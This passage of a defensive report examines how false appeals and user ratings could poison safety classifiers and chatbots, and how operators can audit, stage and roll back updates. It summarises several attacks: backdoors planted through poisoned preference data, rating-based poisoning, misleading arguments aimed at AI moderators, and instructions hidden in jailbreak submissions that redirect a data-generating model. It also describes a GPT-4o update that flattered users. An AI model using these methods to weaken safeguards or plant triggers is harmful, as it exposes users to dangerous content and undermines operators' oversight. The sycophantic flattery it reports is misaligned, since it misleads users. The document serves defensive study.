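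*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee somewhat by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. Cleverer voting may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided they use models that need as few examples as possible.

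### Counting accounts instead of examples

A guarantee against a fixed number of false examples is of little use if each account can send hundreds. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. One version of the method assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs, trains a model for each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. A malicious participant can affect only one group's model, no matter how much false data they supply. In one test with 1,000 participants, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, the method guaranteed correct answers on 81% of handwritten digits.

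The same idea should work for a correction channel, although this is an inference, because Cao and colleagues did not study appeals. The operator would put all corrections from one account in the same part. An attacker with 15 accounts could then corrupt at most 15 parts, and the 40-to-10 decision would stand even if each account sent 1,000 false reports. Examples that outsiders can't influence could go into every part, so each model would have plenty of training data.

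A guarantee against 15 accounts is weak, because the 16 that might overturn the decision would cost only $1.60 at ten cents each. The operator could assign corrections by payment card instead, but even the 50 cards in the earlier example would probably reach about 32 of the 50 parts. The guarantee is much more useful if each part contains verified people, who are harder to fake.

In practice, the attacker would need far more than 16 accounts, because a few false labels seldom change a model's vote. If each of the 50 parts contains the 1,000 original virology examples, the attacker would need 800 false labels to change one model's vote. That would take 400 accounts if the operator counts two reports per account. Because the hash spreads accounts evenly over the parts, the attacker would need about 20,000 accounts to change enough models, compared with only 400 for a single model trained on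 everything. But this protection comes from diluting every user's corrections, including honest ones.

The guarantee also applies when the classifier is wrong. If the models wrongly block a harmless question by 40 votes to 10, corrections from 15 virologists can't unblock it either. The operator would need to correct the examples that all the models share.

### Attackers who adapt over time

Levine and Feizi's proof covers one fixed training set, but someone who files false appeals can test the classifier after each update and then choose what to send next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a way to limit the damage from an attacker who can see everything the learner has done so far. They assume that each new example has a fixed chance of being hostile and that the attacker chooses hostile examples from a limited set.

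Let θ stand for the model's current settings and ℓ(θ) for the damage they cause, such as the error rate on content the attacker cares about. The operator looks for a function λ and a number *C* such that, for any settings and any hostile example,

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ *C*,

where θ′ is the model's settings after the next update and E means the average over chance. Adding this up over many updates makes most of the λ terms cancel, because the settings after one update are the settings before the next. What remains is a difference between the first and last terms, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of updates. The average damage in the long run is therefore at most *C*, whatever the attacker's plan.

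In the simple example of the running average, let the damage be the drift *D*, and choose λ = *nD* / (1 − *v*). The average change in *D* per update is at most (*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*) / *n*, so the average change in λ is at most *v* / (1 − *v*) − *D*. Adding the damage *D* to this bound gives *v* / (1 − *v*), the same limit as before.

For most models, finding a useful λ is much harder. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which score an input by adding up its weighted features. When they tested linear classifiers on pairs of image types, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the calculated limit. The limit also helped them choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. Poorly chosen settings left the classifier much more vulnerable.

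Bose and colleagues also applied the method to a model that rates chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. A fixed language model turned each answer into features, and only the linear part on top learned from the ratings. An operator could build a safety classifier this way. They leave deep learning to future work, so the method doesn't yet cover a classifier whose whole network is retrained.

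In the image tests, the attacker tried to make the classifier worse on ordinary data as a whole. The operator can use the formula to measure damage on one topic instead, but those tests don't show how tight the limit would be in that case. Assuming a fixed chance of a hostile example also fits poorly with a campaign that sends thousands of reports on one topic in a week. An operator could hold reports back and mix them into training gradually, which would keep the hostile share lower and steadier.

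*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, for adjusting a finished language model to users' preferences. It limits the probability that an attacker changes the result at all, even if the attacker knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. The number of false preferences the guarantee covers in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, it covers only about ten times as many false preferences, which is a smaller share of the total.

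### Topics with few honest corrections

All these defences work poorly when honest corrections are rare. Suppose ten virologists report that the classifier wrongly blocks a technical question, and nobody else has asked anything similar. Ten fake accounts could send reports that look the same. A method that uses only the text and the labels must either accept both groups' corrections or reject both. Unusual wording doesn't help tell them apart, because specialists also use wording that is rare in the classifier's training data.

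The operator can make such a topic harder to poison by adding expert-labelled examples. In the slice with nine harmful examples and one harmless one, 200 more harmful examples would raise the number of false labels needed from 8 to 208. The experts should label harmless questions too, or the classifier may learn to block everything that mentions a virus. Separating questions about reading a lab report from questions about making a virus more contagious also helps, though each narrower slice then needs enough examples of its own.

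The operator can also limit user corrections to a fixed share of each slice. With a limit of 20%, the original virology slice of 1,000 examples could accept at most 250 corrections at normal weight. Even if all of them were false, 72% of the slice would still be harmful, and the simple classifier would keep blocking. More accounts would not help the attacker, but honest users couldn't unblock the topic by themselves either. So when corrections keep reaching the limit, an expert should check whether the original labels are wrong.

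## Poisoned user ratings in chatbot training

Chatbots learn from users' ratings much as a safety classifier could learn from appeals. Researchers have poisoned such ratings in experiments, and in 2026 one team also poisoned a safety classifier through its update process.

### How ratings train a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

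If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If a safe answer scores two points more than a harmful one, the model predicts that people will choose the safe answer 88% of the time. An honest rating matches this prediction and barely changes the scores, while a false rating contradicts it and at first changes them about seven times as much (0.88 against 0.12). This difference shrinks as the predicted probability falls toward 50%.

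Like a safety classifier, a reward model learns from people's labels to score text. Some newer methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

### An attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. A rating can only reinforce something the model has already said, so the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false one. The prompting step still works on newer models, with GPT-5 giving the false statement 43% of the time.

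The researchers then retrained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. They checked the results on another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. For comparison, they also put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

| What the attacker taught the model | Attacker's access | Poisoned answers, multiple choice | Poisoned answers, open-ended |
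|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented creatures | Direct insertion | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about invented creatures | Prompts and ratings | 51–65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure computer code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

Without poisoning, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time for the invented creatures and 34% of the time for the financial news, so the attack accounts for only part of the 81% in the news experiment. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the creature experiments, so an operator relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

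The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned, it mostly went back to its earlier answers about the creatures and the news. With half of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

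The training method also mattered. With DPO, the figures for the invented creatures were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but they are far below KTO's 51–65%. The researchers also note that commercial chatbots may have safeguards that open models lack.

The multiple-choice results may be the better guide to a safety classifier, because a classifier also chooses between fixed labels rather than composing an answer. Loosening a filter also resembles the insecure code attack more than the one involving invented creatures, since it shifts a judgement the model already makes. Even under a cap of two reports per account, an attacker would need only 100 accounts to submit 200 false ratings.

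### Share or number of false examples

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, although an earlier study had suggested the opposite. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who helped train a chatbot with RLHF. The annotator wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The annotator added a trigger word to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better.

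Only 212 false ratings, or 0.5% of the data, were enough to poison the smaller of two reward models. It preferred the safe answer in 42.5% of test pairs that contained the trigger, down from 73.3%, but was as accurate as before on ordinary prompts. The backdoor reached the chatbot itself only when about 5% of the ratings, roughly 2,100, were false. During the chatbot's training, the reward model rates the answers instead of the annotator, so the attacker has less control.

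Based on one comparison, Rando and Tramèr suggested that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Two training passes over data with 3% poison exposed the chatbot to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and Rando and Tramèr never varied the size of the dataset. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an attacker sent the same number of false ratings to a larger operator.

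*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different sizes in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

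Both results can be right, because the attacks differ in almost every respect. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote whole documents, including the behaviour the model should copy. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could only mislabel answers that someone else's model had written, and the false preference then had to persist through a second round of training. A model may also learn to produce gibberish on cue more easily than it learns to obey any harmful request.

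Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training in which a chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests. Whether a trigger made the model comply again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But nearly all the added examples were harmless instructions. The training data always had equal numbers of refused harmful requests and poisoned examples, so correct examples on the same subject never outnumbered the false ones.

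As in the earlier virology example, a large training set is unlikely to dilute false appeals unless much of it concerns the topic under attack.

Operators cannot use the 5% or the 250 to estimate how many false appeals would loosen a safety classifier, because both figures come from attacks on text-generating models that rely on a trigger. Honest users never type the trigger, so no correct label contradicts the attacker's examples. But an attacker who wants a classifier to allow ordinary virology questions has to outweigh the correct labels on such questions.

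The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which poisoning 0.5% of the human preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, so 5% is not a minimum.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger on a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 training labels (0.5% of the total) from "truck" to "car" made the classifier mistake about 96% of trucks for cars. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, so the attack mislabeled roughly one in six of them. The simple virology classifier would not have failed until half the labels were false, so a real one may fail much sooner. However, the experiment used sound rather than text, and its dataset was small.

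### The GPT-4o update

Ratings can also make a chatbot worse when nobody is attacking it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused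 too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of those used to decide whether to release it measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

That trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by the same kind of ratings it had added to the training. If users prefer flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. A trial of a looser safety classifier could mislead its operator in the same way. Users would run into fewer blocks and give better ratings, and those who received harmful answers might be among the most satisfied.

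### What user feedback is worth

The simplest protection would be to stop training on feedback, but the operator would then lose information that may not be available elsewhere. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much a user's complaint helps a model correct its own answer.

The researchers first took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model make four faulty versions of each, every one with a different kind of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. They then asked a large model and a small one to improve each of the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a complaint about it. They did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the new answer fixed the problem.

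| Answers | Model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors | Small | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. In the real conversations, an AI judge decided whether the new answer addressed the complaint, and a model can address a complaint more easily if it has read it. People who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with them only slightly more often than expected by chance.

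AI judges were also bad at recognising useful complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the real conversations in which only the model that saw the complaint fixed the problem. When a strong AI judge compared the two new answers, it preferred the corrected one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. An operator that lets an AI model decide which complaints are useful may discard those that contain new information.

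Not every complaint is suitable for training a shared system. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should affect the answers other users get. Some complaints only expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on answers rewritten to address users' complaints. This helped on a test with short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such disappointing results come partly from AI judges that overlook real corrections.

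That argument doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' other finding, which concerns praise. In two large collections of conversations, the prompts that led users to praise the chatbot were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some seemed to hope that praise would encourage it to go further. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left praise out of their study.

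Complaints about factual errors therefore seem well worth keeping, while approval of an answer is poor evidence that the answer was safe. An appeal against a safety classifier can resemble either kind of feedback. It may point out a real mistake, such as a blocked question about a lab report, or it may come from someone who would have praised the chatbot for a dangerous answer and is complaining because they didn't get one. The complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested on inserted errors were all honest and correct, so their results don't show how well a model can tell these two kinds of appeal apart.

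### Arguing with an AI reviewer

Someone who files an appeal both writes the disputed text and proposes its label, which gives them more control than the user in Hillel and colleagues' study. If the operator accepts the label without review, filing an appeal is close to inserting examples directly, which worked 97% of the time in multiple choice. If a reviewer decides the label, the attacker has to mislead the reviewer first.

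*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a false objection misleads an AI moderator. Each model first judged whether a social media post was hateful. It then read a comment, supposedly from a human reviewer, that argued for the wrong answer, and judged the post again. Some comments only contradicted the model. Others proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both.

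The table shows each model's accuracy on one of the two datasets, before and after the kind of comment that lowered its overall accuracy most.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 56% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 38% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65% | 60% | 91% | 30% |

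An attacker who wants to loosen a filter needs the reviewer to label hateful posts harmless. Most of the models were harder to push towards "harmless" than towards "hateful", and Gemma could hardly be pushed that way at all. But Llama-3.1-8B was easier to push towards "harmless". An operator that tests only how often its AI reviewer changes its label could miss this difference, so it should test each direction separately.

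The effect depended heavily on the quality of the argument. A comment that merely contradicted GPT-5.1 reduced its accuracy on hateful posts by less than three percentage points, while the strongest comments reduced it by more than 21. Adding a second comment with a new kind of argument lowered accuracy further. Neutrally asking the model to reconsider did not restore its accuracy, so an operator that wants a second opinion should use a reviewer that hasn't seen the comments. Telling the models to reason step by step or to be wary of misleading comments helped but did not solve the problem.

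These results probably overstate the risk from a typical appeal. Lu and colleagues presented their comments as a reviewer's, and a model may give more weight to a reviewer than to a user with an obvious interest in the outcome. They also knew the correct answer in every case and wrote their comments to oppose it. But the weakness isn't confined to hate speech, since legal arguments changed AI models' verdicts in a similar way in Suttle and Lillis's experiments.

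### Poisoning a safety classifier directly

A brief search found no experiment that retrained a safety classifier on false appeals. The closest is Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, who attacked a classifier through examples of harmful requests that it had missed. They targeted a method called Rapid Response, which works as follows:

1. The operator finds a new jailbreak that got past the classifier.
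2. A language model writes several variations of it.
3. The operator adds these to the training data with the label "unsafe" and retrains the classifier.

According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards use this method. Their own tests used Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier from Meta, and a training set of 6,000 examples, half of them harmless.

The attacker in this experiment can't choose labels or touch the harmless examples. They can only submit jailbreaks, and the operator discards any that don't work. The researchers hid instructions in some of the jailbreaks. The instructions did nothing while the operator checked the submission, but caused the model in the second step to write text of the attacker's choosing instead of variations. About 18 such submissions were enough to poison 1% of the training data.

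With this 1%, the researchers could make the classifier block a particular kind of harmless content. It blocked 98% of questions about professional law in one test and every multiple-choice question in another. It blocked an average of 78% of questions across five targeted subjects, but under 5% of questions on other subjects. A rival or a prankster could use this attack to make a chatbot useless for one profession.

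The researchers could also make the classifier miss harmful requests, even though every example they added was labeled "unsafe". They took harmless texts on some theme, removed all mention of the theme, and added what was left to the training data. The training data then contained similar texts labeled "safe" when they mentioned the theme and "unsafe" when they didn't, and the classifier seems to have learned that the theme was a sign of safety. In one test, it missed 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the theme, and 98% when they mentioned it in wording that had never appeared in training. For another theme it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier trained on clean data.

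This loosens the filter only for harmful requests that contain the theme. A small group that kept the theme secret could use it for a long time, and a test set without the theme would not reveal the weakness.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences against the hidden instructions. In one, an AI model screened each submission first, missing 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagging 4% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through. In the other, they replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. In the test on professional law, this cut the share of questions the classifier wrongly blocked from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten instructions, and they expect an attacker who adapted to these defences to do better.

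Neither defence would help if the poisoned text reached the training data by another route. When the researchers skipped the second step and added the altered texts directly, the classifier still learned to trust the theme, and so did a much smaller classifier from Meta.

This matters for operators that train on rejected appeals to balance the "harmless" labels from successful ones. The SpamBayes researchers had assumed that an attacker whose messages are all labelled "spam" can only make a filter stricter. Huang and colleagues' results show that wrong "unsafe" labels can also make a filter miss unsafe content. An operator should therefore check samples of both rejected and granted appeals before training on them.

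## Holdout audits, staged release and rollback

False corrections affect users only after the operator deploys the retrained classifier. Until then, the operator can test it, compare it with the old version and decide not to release it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should put careful validation and deployment ahead of robust models, which are built to withstand attack but cost more to train and are usually less accurate. They calculate that if 1% of inputs are disguised attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do better. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then by the same formula the robust model does better as long as its accuracy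 is above about 47%. Raff and colleagues accept that such a difference in harm can justify robust training, so an operator guarding against dangerous requests may need it as well as careful validation and deployment.

### A test set that appeals can't change

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, which every new version of the classifier must classify accurately before launch. Such a holdout set reveals poisoning only if the people who can influence the training data can't also influence the test data. Kaspersky's poisoned models passed their tests partly because the test data contained the same poison.

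The examples should therefore come from outside the appeals channel. The operator can draw requests at random from all its traffic, including those the classifier allowed, and add harmful requests written by subject experts. The traffic still includes attackers' requests, so attackers could fill the virology slice with their own wording. Taking only one or two examples from each account would limit this.

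The people who label the holdout set should not also decide appeals. Otherwise, a bribed reviewer or a false explanation that fooled the appeal reviewers would affect the test too. The holdout labellers should see only the content and the rules.

Staff who train the classifier should get the score for each slice of the holdout set, but not the examples. Otherwise, someone under pressure to pass the test could add near-copies of the examples to the training data. Even without seeing the examples, a team that tests dozens of versions and keeps the one that scores best will gradually fit its classifier to the test.

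The holdout set also needs renewing, because people's requests change. An operator might replace a quarter of it every three months, on dates fixed in advance so that a wave of complaints can't trigger a change. The operator should run the current classifier on both the outgoing and incoming examples. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the new examples are harder.

### Using overturned appeals to "fix" the test

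Suppose the holdout set contains 400 harmful virology questions, and the old classifier catches 380 of them, or 95%. After a campaign of false appeals, the retrained classifier catches only 160, or 40%. An engineer notices that many of the missed questions resemble ones that reviewers recently ruled harmless, concludes that the holdout set is out of date, and relabels 230 of the 240 missed questions as harmless.

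The poisoned version now catches 160 of the remaining 170 harmful questions, or 94%, and passes. The old classifier still blocks at least 210 of the relabelled questions, so it appears to have a serious false-positive problem. The poisoned version therefore looks better than the sound one on the altered test.

Some holdout labels will be wrong, and an appeal can be a good reason to check them. The holdout labellers should recheck them without seeing the appeal, and the operator should mix the disputed questions with others so that nobody can tell which ones users complained about. If a new version passes only with the changed labels, an expert who didn't work on it should read the relabelled questions before release. When the operator changes a rule, it should relabel the whole slice, since relabelling only the questions people complained about would again let users control the test through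 appeals.

### Measuring recall in each slice

If virology makes up 1% of harmful content and recall there falls from 95% to 40%, overall recall falls by

0.01 × (95 − 40) = 0.55 percentage points.

The overall figure would be 94.45% instead of 95%, which an operator could easily take for chance variation.

Such a collapse is easy to see within the slice. With only ten harmful virology examples, a classifier with 95% recall would miss three or more about 1% of the time, while one with 40% recall would do so about 99% of the time.

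Smaller falls take far more examples. Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 92%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it knows the old recall exactly, it needs

[(1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842√(0.92 × 0.08)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

harmful examples. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 383 examples, the operator would expect about 19 misses if nothing had changed and 31 if recall had fallen to 92%, and it would raise the alarm at 27.

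If the operator doesn't know the old version's recall, it can run both versions on the same examples and count only the disagreements. Suppose the new version misses 13 questions that the old one caught, and catches 2 that the old one missed. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this bad for the new version about 0.4% of the time.

Testing 100 slices this way requires 38,300 harmful examples. Labelling them at five minutes each would take about 3,200 hours, much of it expert work. Even if nothing were wrong, a 5% false-alarm rate per slice would produce about five false alarms at every release. If the slices were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

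The operator could set the false-alarm rate for each slice at 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it would then need about 994 examples per slice, or 99,400 in all. Retesting only the slices that raise an alarm, with 383 fresh examples each, needs fewer examples. It reduces the expected number of false alarms from five per release to one every four releases, but also lowers the chance of confirming a real fall from 80% to 64%.

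Most operators will have to choose which topics to test most thoroughly. Testing the ten most dangerous topics with 383 examples each and the other 90 with ten each would take 4,730 examples. This would miss small drops in performance on the 90 topics but catch most collapses.

A slice can also have poor recall without any attack. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups. An operator should compare each slice with its own past results, not with the overall average. Weak slices also need larger samples, because results near 50% vary more by chance. Detecting a three-point fall from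 61.3% would take about 1,640 examples instead of 383.

### Offline tests and live traffic

In its model card for the image classifier, OpenAI (2026) reports offline and online evaluations separately. In an offline test, the operator already knows which images are abusive, so it can calculate recall. In live traffic, nobody knows how many abusive images users have uploaded, but reviewers can check the images the classifier flags to calculate its precision, the share of flags that are right.

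Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. The comparison doesn't measure either tool's recall, because both could be missing the same images.

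Precision in a test can also differ greatly from precision in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 99% of its flags will be right in a test where half the images are abusive, but only about 8% will be right in use if one upload in 1,000 is abusive.

OpenAI's partners also tested the image classifier on their own content. At the AI company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures can't be used to compare the classifier's accuracy at each company, because the companies counted different outcomes on different traffic.

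*When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) concludes that ordinary AI features at Spotify can skip live testing if offline scores have been reliable in the past, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. Noise also makes past reliability hard to judge. In one example, an offline test seemed to explain 24% of the variation in live results when the true figure was 60%. The assumptions are even less safe for a safety classifier, because attackers change what they send.

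### Comparing two versions on the same traffic

Before the new classifier makes any decisions, the operator can run it alongside the old one, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. Both score every request, but only the old one blocks anything. The operator then looks at the requests on which they disagree, especially those the old version blocked and the new one would allow.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 daily requests were harmful, and the classifier caught 95 of those and wrongly blocked 2,000 harmless requests. Suppose the new version is meant to halve the wrongful blocks, but false appeals have reduced its recall on virology from 95% to 40%. If one harmful request a day concerns virology, comparing the two versions over a week will turn up about 7,000 newly allowed harmless requests and four newly allowed harmful ones.

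The number of newly allowed requests is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, since the classifier was retrained to allow more harmless requests. Someone reading a small random sample of the 7,000 would probably miss all four harmful ones. But if virology accounts for 1% of the harmless requests too, a virologist would need to read only about 74 requests and would find all four. If there are too many topics for experts to review, the operator can start with those whose scores have shifted most, using the kind of comparison that caught most of the attacks at Kaspersky.

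The comparison covers only what people send while it runs, so an attacker can evade it by waiting until after the release. Backtesting runs both versions on stored traffic, so it can cover several months and more requests on rare topics. Neither method is likely to find a secret theme like those in Huang and colleagues' experiments if nobody has used it yet.

### Finding the corrections behind a change

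If the virologist finds four harmful requests that the new version would allow, the operator needs to know why. It can search the corrections added since the last release for similar text, then check who submitted and approved them. A group of similar corrections would be suspicious if they came from linked accounts or if one reviewer approved them all.

But the similar corrections may not have caused the change, so the operator can retrain the classifier without them and see whether it blocks the four requests again. The RONI defence against spam applied the same idea to single messages, but here the operator removes the whole suspicious group.

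An operator could also routinely train two versions of the classifier, one with all recent user corrections and one without. The requests that only the first version allows would show what the corrections had changed. Because training involves chance, the operator would have to train each version several times to separate the effect of the corrections from random differences. Such repeated training is affordable for a small classifier but expensive for a large one.

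If the classifier still allows the requests after the suspicious corrections are removed, the cause may be a bad rule, faulty synthetic data or wrong "unsafe" labels from rejected appeals.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

After these checks, the operator can let the new version make real decisions for a small share of users. The table continues the example with a poisoned version that passed all the earlier checks.

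| Share of traffic | Requests in a week | Harmful requests | Harmful virology requests | Extra virology requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 700,000 | 700 | 7 | 3.9 |

At 1% of traffic, the poisoned version would take about half a year to let through one extra harmful virology request. A small release therefore limits the damage but is very unlikely to reveal this attack. The silent comparison is a better test because it covers all the traffic without putting anyone at risk. A small release is still useful for finding technical faults and unexpected effects on users.

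User satisfaction is a poor reason to expand the release, as OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update suggests. Before the release begins, an operator should decide which results will stop it and who has the power to stop it.

An attacker may also learn from the trial that the campaign has worked. Someone with 2,500 accounts would have about 25 in a random 1% of users, which might be enough to tell. The operator could leave new and unverified accounts out of the first stage, but that stage's results would then be less typical of all users.

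The operator should keep the old version and its thresholds ready for use throughout the release. They should also practise switching back, because an untested backup may fail when it's needed.

### Auditing what the classifier allows

The operator has to review allowed content to find the harmful requests that appeals never reveal. A random sample of that content covers even the topics that nobody thought to check.

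Random samples are inefficient, however, because harmful requests are rare. In the example, the old classifier lets through about 97,900 requests a day, of which five are harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them a day would find a harmful one about once every 20 days. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests contained no harmful ones, the operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 were harmful. That could still mean nearly 98 missed harmful requests a day, more than the 95 the classifier catches.

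The operator can improve its odds of finding harmful requests by sampling more heavily from dangerous topics and from requests that scored just below the threshold. It then has to divide each count by the sampling rate. If reviewers read one in ten virology requests and find two harmful ones, the best estimate for the topic is 20. The rest of the traffic still needs a small random sample, since a successful attack could push harmful requests far below the threshold.

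These audits require reading the conversations of people who haven't been accused of anything. Removing account details first would reduce the intrusion, though the text may still identify someone.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Another detector can help choose which allowed requests people should read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction telling Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

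On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If these rates applied to the 97,900 allowed requests in the example, the method would flag about 980 harmless requests and four of the five harmful ones. Reviewers would find one harmful request in about every 250 they read, instead of one in every 20,000. The real result would probably be worse, because requests that one classifier has already missed are likely to be harder to detect than average.

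凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article on the method, reports that at the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. A weak model would therefore make a poor second detector. The article also reports that the assessments add less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model.

Self-assessment should be hard to poison through appeals, for two reasons. First, according to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from examples written by a stronger Claude model, Mythos Preview, and then from practice in simulated conversations. Neither stage, as the report describes it, used corrections from users. Second, when Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training, Claude still recognised these kinds of misuse almost as well. This suggests that false labels on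 one topic would have limited influence, though the experiment removed labels and did not falsify any.

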